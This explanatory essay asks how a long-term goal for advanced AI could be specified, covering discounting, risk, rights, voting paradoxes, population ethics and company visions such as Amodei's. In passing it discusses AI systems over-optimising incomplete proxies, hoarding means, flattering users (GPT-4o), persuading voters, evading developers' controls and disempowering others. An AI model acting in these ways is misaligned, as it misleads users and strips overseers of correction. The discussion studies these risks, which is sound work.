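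For outcomes such as extinction, *δ* matters most. If *δ* is 0.1% a year, well-being a thousand years from now counts 37% as much as well-being today, and if it is 1%, about 0.005% as much. Clarke and Whittlestone are concerned with lasting effects such as catastrophe, extinction and value lock-in, and they take the far future to begin about a century after a decision. A goal should therefore specify separately how much weight to give later goods and how much to give later lives.

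### How much risk is acceptable

Bostrom and colleagues want both fast progress and safety, but leave the balance between them to each person's values. A hypothetical example shows how much that balance depends on the earlier answers. Suppose superintelligence would end death from ageing and disease, and building it now carries a 10% chance of human extinction. Waiting ten years would cut that chance to 5%, but 7% of the people now alive would die in the meantime.

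A long-term goal for advanced AI would have to state how much future people count, because people who agree on every fact about the technology could still disagree about whether to pause. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting would halve the risk but 7% of people alive today would die in the meantime. If only people alive today count, society should go ahead, because their expected survival rate is 90% if it builds now and about 88% (93% × 95%) if it waits. If future people count even modestly, society should wait, because halving the risk of extinction is worth far more than the lives lost by waiting.

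The example assumes that the right choice is the one with the best average outcome. A *precautionary* planner would instead choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Nordhaus mentions a version of this idea that maximises consumption on the riskiest path, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines and grain against plague and famine. Precaution does not clearly favour stopping AI, because going without advanced AI also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to prevent.

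A society could also set a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, as regulators of some dangerous industries do. But nobody has reliable data on the chance of an event that has never happened. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that superintelligence would have a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity is one expert's judgment. So somebody would need the authority to decide which estimate to use.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction afterwards, so people would have to be paid in advance, or out of the gains if all goes well. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that making innovators pay for harms to outsiders without rewarding them for benefits to outsiders could discourage useful work. Compensating people is also not the same as getting their consent, since a girl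 in Azerbaijan, for example, might prefer to keep her life and her level of risk as they are.

### Limits that no gain can justify

Some moral limits apply no matter how much good breaking them would do. Gabriel gives the example of punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot, which could be in a society's interest and still be wrong. On this view, rights restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.

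International law provides a short list to start from. Bostrom and colleagues point to *jus cogens*, the rules that no state may set aside, which by general agreement include prohibitions on slavery, torture and genocide. Human rights treaties cover more than these prohibitions. Gabriel notes that people widely accept *negative rights*, which forbid certain harms but do not provide a goal to aim for. *Positive rights*, such as a right to health care, do provide one, but they have less support worldwide.

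Even a short list of absolute limits can conflict with preventing catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that advanced technology will make it cheap and easy to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing this might require intensive surveillance of the whole world, and they want that option available if nothing less would work. A goal that made privacy an absolute limit would forbid such surveillance even to prevent extinction, but allowing an exception would give every government a reason to claim an emergency.

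An absolute limit also needs a rule for small probabilities. Almost any widely used technology has some chance of helping somebody commit torture, so forbidding any such chance would forbid nearly everything. A workable limit might forbid knowingly helping with torture and leave remote risks to the goal's general rule about risk.

### Who may revise the goal

Whoever writes a goal for the coming decades will get some of it wrong. Gabriel, following Rawls, says that principles for AI should be stable, meaning that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. That is a reason to review the principles after a trial period. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence could undermine existing rules. For example, a life sentence would become a much harsher punishment if medicine greatly extended human lives.

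A goal that is too easy to change cannot restrain anyone. Google was able to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Anthropic was able to weaken its promise to pause, because each company could rewrite its own commitment. But a goal that nobody can change would make its authors' mistakes permanent. Gabriel describes an intermediate arrangement proposed by Mahendra Prasad, in which people decide on a "constitution" for AI by discussion and voting and delegate the lower-level rules.

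The speed of revision is also difficult to choose. Bostrom and colleagues fear that events may move faster than treaties, so they want either institutions that can make even constitutional changes quickly or slower AI development. But a process fast enough to respond to an emergency within days can also help somebody seize power.

AI could also weaken consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If it persuaded 90% of voters to change the goal, the vote would satisfy any ordinary amendment rule without showing what people wanted. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if people had their own qualified AI adviser, but then whoever controlled the advisers would have great influence over the result.

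### What would show that the goal had failed

Russell proposes the specific goal of sustainably raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States. Economists already measure living standards, so anyone could check whether the poorest people were approaching that level.

Russell calculates that his goal would require world output of $750 trillion a year, but output could reach that figure while half of humanity became no richer. A better measure would be the income of the poorest tenth. The goal would also need a date, which Russell does not give. A society might decide that the goal was failing if AI had taken over most paid work and the incomes of the poorest tenth had not risen after ten years.

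Trying to agree on a test can reveal disagreements that general language hides. Gabriel cites a review of 84 ethical codes for AI, which found that they converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness". He points out that some people apply fairness only to how a system makes decisions, while others also apply it to who gains and loses. The first group would test for biased decisions, while the second would also test for widening inequality.

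A long-term goal would need more than one indicator, because people who must hit a measured target tend to neglect whatever it leaves out. Since nobody could correct the goal after extinction, the test for irreversible failures has to be an earlier warning sign, such as AI agents repeatedly evading their developers' controls. The goal should specify in advance what happens when that sign appears.

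### The nearest existing list

Bostrom and colleagues come closest to a complete list of this kind. They set out twelve *desiderata*, or desirable features, for policy on superintelligence:

| Heading | Desirable features |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress; AI safety; drastic stabilising measures if catastrophe would otherwise follow; little disruption |
| Allocation | A share of the benefit for everyone who bears the risk; a small part of great wealth for widely acceptable causes; reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power |
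| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" asks how superintelligence should change the priorities people already have, and deliberately avoids choosing an ethical theory. Someone mildly in favour of a basic income today, for example, should favour it more strongly if AI makes it very cheap. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach because it gives each starting position a direction to move in. Its advantage is that people with opposed politics can use the same list of policy goals.

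The list covers the period of change far more fully than company missions do. A goal could describe an excellent future and still fail if institutions collapsed before then or the people in charge did not understand the technology. The list also treats the creation of new minds as a policy matter.

But the list gives only a direction, without an end point. It does not specify what counts as a benefit, how much weight future people should have or how much risk is acceptable. The absolute prohibitions of international law appear only in a footnote, and there is no test of failure. The items can also conflict, since fast progress may reduce safety, and continuity in wealth appeals less to someone who thinks the present distribution is unjust. Bostrom and colleagues say that the list is incomplete. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains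 that readers cannot tell how many of the important considerations the list covers.

### A checklist for proposed goals

A goal can leave some of the following questions open, provided that it says who will answer them and by what procedure.

1. **Who counts?** Does the goal include future people, animals and any AI systems that can suffer?
2. **What is a benefit?** Is it getting what one wants, being well, having capabilities, or something else?
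3. **How are benefits shared?** Does the goal seek the largest total, give priority to the worst off or guarantee everyone a minimum?
4. **How far ahead does it look?** How much weight do later goods and later lives have?
5. **How much risk is acceptable?** For what gain, and by whose estimate?
6. **Which limits are absolute?** Do they hold even in an emergency?
7. **Who may revise it?** By what procedure, and how quickly?
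8. **What would show failure?** What would people observe, by when, and what would happen next?

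## Why such a goal is difficult to write down

A committee that answered all eight questions might still not have a usable goal. The committee could leave out something people value, or its members could disagree in ways that no voting rule resolves well. The moral principles it started from could also contradict one another, in which case even one person writing the goal alone would get stuck.

### Leaving something out

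King Midas wanted both food and gold but asked only for gold, so he starved. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of omission does harm. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a powerful machine a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for these preferences that covers only some of the attributes. The machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

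Suppose a society divides 30 units of resources among health, income and autonomy. The true value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to one area adds less than the one before. The official goal includes only health and income, so its score is the sum of those two square roots.

| Health, income, autonomy | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
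| 5, 5, 20 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 6.32 | 9.49 |
| 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The incomplete goal helps at first, because this society began with plenty of autonomy and little health or income. Once all three have equal shares, pursuing the goal further does harm. True value falls from 9.49 to 7.75, while the measured score rises from 6.32 to 7.75, so anyone who followed only the score would see steady progress. A unit left in autonomy adds nothing to the score, so a machine that maximises the score moves it to health or income, even without any hostility to autonomy.

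In this example, autonomy cannot fall below zero, and the society loses less than a fifth of its peak value. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also assume that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds, for example, when returns shrink towards nothing as an attribute grows and some technical requirements are met.

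Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. In the table's first row, this would freeze autonomy at 20, so the society would avoid the later loss but miss the gain from moving to equal shares. It is also hard to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The other is to let the person revise the proxy as the world changes. In the model, this guarantees improvement for a while if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not obstruct the revision. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome, though each is difficult to build.

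A long-term goal for humanity would usually work differently from the proxy in this model. Legislators who adopted "health and income" as a national goal would notice people losing their freedom and would probably stop long before the last row. The theorem matters most when something pursues a goal exactly as written, without limit, and nobody can change the wording. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on users' ratings had the same flaw on a small scale, but the company could withdraw the update. The theorem is a reason to let people revise a goal, and to be wary of giving any fixed version of it to a very capable system.

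A goal that listed everything people value would still be inadequate if it also rewarded the wrong things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy for the intended goal can go badly wrong if it treats a means as slightly valuable in itself. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a system earns 100 points when it reaches its final goal but must then wait 1,000 periods before trying again, so it averages about 0.1 points a period. If the proxy also awards 5 points for each period the system holds the means, the system scores far more by keeping the means and never using it to reach the goal. A society that counted computing power as even a small achievement in itself could make a similar mistake.

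### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective a designer gives an AI system with a contract. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation, but lawyers and economists know from long experience that people can hardly ever write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

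Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of a situation, describing it would cost too much, or no court could check what had happened. Others are deliberate. The two sides may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or leave a question to a judge who will have better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see parallels to all of these in AI design, and conclude that misstated objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

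Contracts work even though they leave terms out, because laws and customs fill the gaps. If an employer pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, and that could change if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust solution will require AI systems to consult norms outside their own objectives, as the worker does.

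Incompleteness looks less alarming in this comparison than in the theorem, because courts can fill gaps, as they have done with national constitutions for centuries. But a judge who interprets a contract for peas has authority over both sides and can draw on their shared customs. No court has that authority over every country and AI company, and people across the world share fewer customs than two traders in the same market. Whoever writes a goal for humanity would have to decide who fills its gaps as well as what to include in it.

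### Systems that stay uncertain about the objective

Stuart Russell proposes that, instead of being given a fixed objective, a machine should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and should learn about them from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system designed this way may value human input because it improves the system's estimate of those preferences.

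Suppose an AI system estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it first asks someone who knows whether the plan is good, it will carry out the plan only if it is, and the expected value rises to 6. If the system instead put the chance that the plan was good at 100%, it would calculate no gain from asking, even if the plan was bad.

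The benefit of asking depends on how often the person judges correctly. If they were right only 60% of the time, asking would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no more than acting alone. People might judge that badly when a plan's effects would take decades to appear.

Russell's approach works well against the danger of an AI confidently pursuing a mistaken goal, and it means developers don't have to write down everything people want before building a system. But it deals better with ignorance of one person's wishes than with disagreement among many people. If half the population wants a plan and half does not, asking more questions will show the extent of the disagreement more precisely but won't settle it.

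### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose that three equally large groups have to choose the top priority for advanced AI, and that they rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Growth | Caution | Equality |
| Group 2 | Caution | Equality | Growth |
| Group 3 | Equality | Growth | Caution |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer growth to caution. Groups 1 and 2 prefer caution to equality. Groups 2 and 3 prefer equality to growth. Whichever of the three is chosen, two thirds of the population would therefore vote to replace it with one of the others. The majority has no consistent ranking even though each group does.

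Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the final winner. Equality wins if the first vote is between growth and caution and the winner then faces equality, but growth wins if the first vote is between caution and equality and the winner then faces growth.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved something more general, and Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, explore the connection. Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking without contradictions, so that if society prefers growth to caution and caution to equality, it also prefers growth to equality. He asked whether any such rule could meet four conditions:

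- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people hold.
- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Society's ranking of growth and caution depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of equality.
- **No dictator.** No individual's preferences always become society's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

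With at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all four conditions. Allowing the collective ranking to contradict itself is a poor solution. Livson and Prokopenko prove that a rule meeting the other conditions can then produce a cycle through every option, which leaves society with no overall ranking.

### Which condition to give up

*Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into joint decisions. Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues apply it to AI in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They draw the general lesson from decades of work on Arrow's theorem that a group has to weaken the independence condition if it wants to avoid dictators, ruling cliques and individual vetoes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models by several measures at once, also identifies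 independence as the most demanding condition, and favours relaxing one condition so that the others can all hold.

This is a reasonable concession. What people think of equality may well tell us something about how strongly they prefer growth to caution. But many rules become available once independence goes, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. With growth, caution and equality in place of their A, B and C, the votes are:

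| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Growth | Caution | Equality |
| 4 | Growth | Equality | Caution |
| 9 | Caution | Equality | Growth |
| 4 | Equality | Growth | Caution |
| 2 | Equality | Caution | Growth |

Three respectable voting methods each produce a different goal from the same votes. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Equality wins with 25 points, against 24 for caution and 20 for growth. *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is equality, and growth then beats caution by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time and, when the results form a cycle, ignores the narrowest victory. Here that is growth's win over caution, so caution comes first.

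The way options are listed can also change which one wins. In another of the paper's examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If the option with the most first choices wins, the group goes to the Indian restaurant with 48% of the vote. Whoever drafts a list of possible goals for AI could change the result in the same way by dividing a popular goal into two similar ones.

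AI companies already face these choices when they train chatbots. In a common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and the company fits a scoring formula to their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions this method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and near-duplicate answers can change the result. The method can also rank an answer below one that everyone liked less, because a single formula must score every answer.

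The survey also describes handling cycles with a *maximal lottery*, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. For the 23 voters, caution would have a 7 in 11 chance, growth 3 in 11 and equality 1 in 11. This suits a chatbot, which can vary its answers to a disputed question over millions of conversations, but it is much less suitable for a goal for humanity. A society makes some decisions only once, such as whether to build superintelligence.

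Arrow's theorem uses only the order in which people rank the options, not how strongly they feel. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that this restriction may not apply to AI systems. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under fairly mild assumptions, reveal how strongly a population feels. This would distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is bitterly and evenly divided, which a single comparison cannot do.

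When people report how strongly they feel, somebody has to decide whether one person's 10 out of 10 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3 but reports 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the rating that person wanted. Using the median would prevent this, but it would also ignore how far the third person's opinion was from the others'.

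The theorem shows that no rule can handle every possible pattern of disagreement, but it does not predict that real votes will go in circles. If everyone could place the options on the same line from most cautious to fastest, and preferred options closer to their own favourite, majority voting would not produce a cycle. Researchers can find out whether public opinion about AI is that orderly. When people disagree, a collective goal therefore depends partly on the procedure for choosing it, but a collective choice is still possible.

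### Moral principles that contradict one another

A single person who wanted to be impartial would face a different problem, which is how to compare populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about this, and Eckersley summarises two of them. Four imaginary worlds illustrate the simpler one, with 100 standing for an excellent life and 1 to 3 for a life barely worth living.

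| World | Population | Well-being per person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| B | The same 1 million, plus 999 million others | 101 for the first million, 1 for the others |
| C | 1 billion | 2 |
| D | 1 billion | 3 |

World B seems no worse than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the people added have lives worth living. World C seems at least as good as B, because it has the same number of people, equal well-being and a higher average (2 rather than 1.1). World D is clearly better than C, since everybody gains, so D is better than A. But many people are sure that a world of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which would make A at least as good as D. Each of these judgments is plausible, but they cannot all be true.

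Familiar theories avoid the conflict by rejecting one of these judgments. A planner who maximises total well-being accepts that D is better than A, which philosophers call the *repugnant conclusion*. A planner who maximises average well-being holds that B is worse than A, but would even prefer adding a thousand people in torment at −100 to world A over adding a million people with good lives at 50. Adding the tormented people would lower the average only to 99.8, whereas adding the million would lower it to 75.

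Arrhenius's other theorem shows that a cleverer formula will not help, because every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. Two of these are the repugnant conclusion and the preference for adding tormented people. Another is that one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off, and a fourth is that no number of wonderful new lives could make up for one person's life going from barely worth living to slightly worse than nothing.

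Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for AI because most AI systems pursue an objective that ranks every outcome they might produce. A system that allocates doctors' time trades some people's length of life against others' quality of life and fertility, even if its designers never think of it that way. Britain's National Health Service already makes similar trade-offs when it values each year of life according to its quality, and the theorems apply to that measure too. Training a system on human judgments does not avoid the contradiction, because a system that turns conflicting judgments into one complete ranking has to overrule some of them.

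Economists usually take the size of the population as given. A goal for the next twenty years could do the same and avoid the comparison between A and D, but a longer-term goal for advanced AI could not. Most medical systems today fall in between, because each decision they make has only a slight effect on who is born, although these effects can add up.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

Eckersley proposes building the uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let a system treat some outcomes as incomparable. In the example above, it could leave A and B unranked, and D and A unranked, while still ranking D above C. He proves that at least two comparisons in any such circle must be left undecided. The objective may then fail to determine what the system should do. The system could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these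 is ideal.

The other way is to attach probabilities to moral judgments, for example by treating it as 75% likely that B is no worse than A. The contradiction then limits how confident a system can be. In a circle of n judgments, they cannot all have less than a 1/n chance of being wrong, so at least one of the four judgments about the imaginary worlds must have at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

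A planner who is unsure which moral theory is correct might go further and weight the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is correct. Eckersley objects that this requires an exchange rate between theories that measure different things. Suppose 8 billion people now have an average well-being of 50, and a planner is 90% confident that average well-being matters and 10% confident that the total does. The planner decides that one point of average well-being is worth 8 billion points of total well-being. This rate seems natural because raising today's average by one point raises the total by 8 billion.

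| Policy | Change on the average view | Change on the total view, converted | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people at 60 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 16 billion people at 45 | −5 | +40 | −0.5 |
| 800 billion people at 45 | −5 | +4,450 | +440.5 |

The exchange rate gives sensible results until technology makes a vast population possible. After that, the planner's choices depend entirely on the theory the planner thinks is probably false. A different exchange rate would delay this, but there is no neutral way to choose one. Some philosophers imagine a parliament in which moral theories vote or bargain, but Eckersley thinks this approach has a version of the same problem.

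The objection rules out a formula that would make moral uncertainty harmless, but there is still a case for admitting the uncertainty. A planner who knows that the exchange rate is arbitrary has good reason to avoid irreversible steps that depend on it. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose open-ended objectives are certain will nearly always try to disempower others, while those whose objectives are uncertain will do so only in response to a broad threat. He offers no proof, and an agent with uncertain objectives might still seek power to keep its options open.

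### Whether humanity has a coherent goal at all

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) go further in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, arguing that humanity lacks "a coherent, self-consistent objective function", so it makes no sense to ask AI to serve humanity's best interests. They point to wars, colonialism and environmental destruction as evidence that societies regularly benefit some groups at the expense of others. They also cite moral judgments that changed with circumstances. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many democracies that had treated privacy as almost inviolable came to see refusing to share health data as irresponsible.

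In their view, people have been able to live with incompatible goals because institutions were slow and damage often stayed local. Advanced AI would remove both limits and expose the contradictions faster than governments could adapt. They therefore want policy to focus on who controls AI, how fast companies deploy it and what incentives those companies have, rather than on giving it the right values.

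Much of this is a persuasive warning about speed, but the evidence does not establish that humanity has no common goal. Sornette and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to argue that no definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial. The theorem supports this only if fairness must include the independence condition. The Borda count and ranked pairs both produce consistent rankings, have no dictator and treat all voters alike.

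The historical evidence also has other explanations. People who share a goal can still fail to achieve it if they cannot trust each other to cooperate, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. An arms race or a collapsing fishery may therefore show a failure of coordination rather than a lack of common interests. The change in attitudes to privacy might reflect a fairly stable concern to prevent serious harm, applied to a new danger.

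Sornette and colleagues themselves accept two points of agreement. The first is a minimal morality, grounded in biology rather than custom, that aims to limit suffering and, where possible, promote human welfare. The second is humanity's common objective of survival, which they regard as a "negative constraint" that rules out some outcomes but gives no guidance on trade-offs among the rest.

A negative constraint can still be useful. Suppose the three groups in the voting example are given a fourth option, the collapse of civilisation, and all rank it last. Majority voting still produces a cycle among growth, caution and equality, but any rule that respects unanimity will rank collapse below all three. This partial ranking is enough to reject some policies.

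The groups could also agree on minimums. The first might insist that average incomes keep rising, the second that independent experts test powerful models before release, and the third that the poorest tenth of people become no poorer. A single policy might meet all three demands, even though each group would have liked more of what it values most. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because the groups are only sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, not ranking them all. Similarly, a rule against causing extinction or mass suffering does not require anyone to decide whether world A is better than world D.

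Minimums have limits too. If the growth group demanded incomes that rose by 5% a year and the caution group demanded a complete halt, there might be no policy that satisfied both. When several policies meet every minimum, the minimums give no reason to choose one over another. And people who all rank extinction last may still disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

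## Goals that name an outcome: capability, abundance, well-being, human control

Minimums can rule out bad policies, but they give a laboratory little idea of what to build. Researchers and companies have also proposed positive goals, most often greater capability, material abundance, human well-being or human control of the future. None settles all eight questions on the checklist.

### Capability

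Many AI researchers already share a target, AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that this target makes the field worse at choosing its goals. They describe six traps that AI research can fall into anyway, and that talk of AGI deepens:

| Trap | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | Researchers who disagree about what AGI is all claim to be building it |
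| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Researchers call a model's ability to link objects to their context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a moral or political choice as a technical one | Definitions of "universal" intelligence ignore whose idea of intelligence they use |
| Goal lottery | Incentives or luck select a goal that has little merit | Researchers chase top scores on popular tests |
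| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for | A company advertises a system for every task, so nobody can test it under normal conditions |
| Normalized exclusion | A few people set goals for everyone | Firms with the most computing power direct the field |

OpenAI has used two different definitions of AGI. Its charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Press reports in December 2024 said that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition and not the other. A machine able to do most jobs might earn its maker little if competition pushed prices low enough. An advertising system could also earn $100 billion without being general.

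Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their goals in highly specific terms, and that the field pursue many worthwhile goals by many routes. They also recommend that users, data annotators, experts from other disciplines and people affected by the results help set those goals.

Defenders of AGI as a goal reply that a shared target organises research by attracting talent and letting scattered teams build on one another's work. Two contests partly support this. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest from about 26% to 15%, and most of the field soon adopted its method. AlphaFold succeeded in a similar contest, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before they are published. But both contests had targets so specific that everyone could see who had won, so they are better evidence for the first recommendation than for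 AGI as a goal.

A better argument for AGI is that aiming at generality has led to discoveries that narrower aims might have missed. Developers trained large language models to predict text and found that the same model could translate, summarise and write code. Someone working only on translation would have had little reason to look for such a model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also concede that an improved definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, have proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation in driving.

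Even if generality is a productive research aim, it is not a purpose for society, because it leaves open who should benefit, what counts as a benefit and how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory that built AGI and kept it for itself would still have reached the goal. If the field wants one overarching aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a purpose, but it is about as vague as the companies' missions.

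### Abundance and cures

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a more concrete outcome in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might achieve in 5 to 10 years what would have taken human biologists 50 to 100. It could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan.

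Other leaders have made similar promises. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* referred to "increasing abundance" and "turbocharging the global economy". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade, and he has predicted "radical abundance". Much of this needs no philosophical defence, because almost everyone wants outcomes such as a cure for cancer.

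These visions include some mention of how the benefits would be distributed, although critics sometimes complain that they leave it out. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the benefits of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". Sam Altman warned in *Three Observations* (2025) that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and raised the idea of giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power. Hassabis has called fair distribution a political question. In his essay's section on poverty, Amodei was less confident that AI could reduce inequality than that it could invent new technology. In his most hopeful scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large after ten years.

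These visions lack a mechanism for sharing the benefits of AI, because none of them commits a company or a government to paying for it. Inventing a cure is not enough to get it to the people who need it. Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2023, most of them young children in Africa, although treatment often costs only a few dollars.

Some goods cannot become abundant. Altman himself expected land and some luxuries to become more expensive as other prices fell. If 1,000 families want the same 100 houses by the sea and every family becomes ten times richer, the price of the houses will rise and 900 families will still not get one.

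Amodei also argued that people can find an activity meaningful even if a machine does it better, since few people are the best in the world at anything, and that meaning comes mostly from relationships. There is some reason for doubt in a study that Marie Jahoda and her colleagues made in the early 1930s of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose main factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in public life. But they were also poor, and most people in their country still expected to work. People might cope much better with losing their jobs if they were rich and everyone else had lost theirs too.

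A goal of abundance covers the checklist's question about benefits quite well, and anybody can check whether cancer deaths have fallen. But it specifies little about how to divide the gains, how much risk to take for them, or who may change course. Two people could both want every cure in Amodei's essay and still disagree about whether to take ten more years to make the technology safe.

### Well-being

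Abundance is useful only for what it does to people's lives, so some researchers want to aim at well-being directly. A developer could start by measuring how well a chatbot's answers support well-being.

Hilliard and colleagues published a test of this kind, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). They asked 28 language models 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith, and used other language models to grade many of the answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and models tended to be weakest on faith, character and meaning.

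The benchmark combines the seven scores by taking their *geometric mean*, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 30 in the other would have an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77. This makes it harder for developers to make up for neglecting one area by excelling in the rest. The geometric mean partly guards against the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified, in which a machine sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out, but it protects only the seven areas on the list.

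The choice of areas is open to dispute. Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, sells technology to churches and other religious organisations, and an atheist may not think a good adviser needs to do well on faith. More seriously, the benchmark grades a chatbot's answers without tracking how its users' lives go, so a chatbot could score well for its advice on friendship even if a user talks to it every evening instead of seeing friends.

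Measuring people takes longer but gives better evidence. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how long to talk, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. A trial that assigned the amount of use could test whether heavier use causes these outcomes.

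Training for well-being is riskier than measuring it. In its published principles for its models, revised in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a developer turned such a principle into a score and trained a model to maximise it, the model might learn to give answers that only sound caring. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when training on users' approval made the model flatter them.

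Governments already measure well-being on a larger scale. The British Treasury lets officials value policies in *WELLBYs*, where one WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. The Treasury's central value for a WELLBY is £13,000 in 2019 prices. If an AI tutor raised the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.2 points for a year, it would produce 2,000 WELLBYs, worth £26 million.

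A goal of producing as many WELLBYs as possible would answer several questions on the checklist. It would count living people whom researchers can survey, treat their reported satisfaction as the benefit, and add up the points regardless of who gets them. A fall in satisfaction would be a clear sign of failure. But each of these answers is open to dispute. Future people and animals cannot fill in a survey, and people who have adapted to hardship may report that they are content. A very persuasive AI might also raise people's answers without improving anything else in their lives.

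### OpenAI's statement on human control

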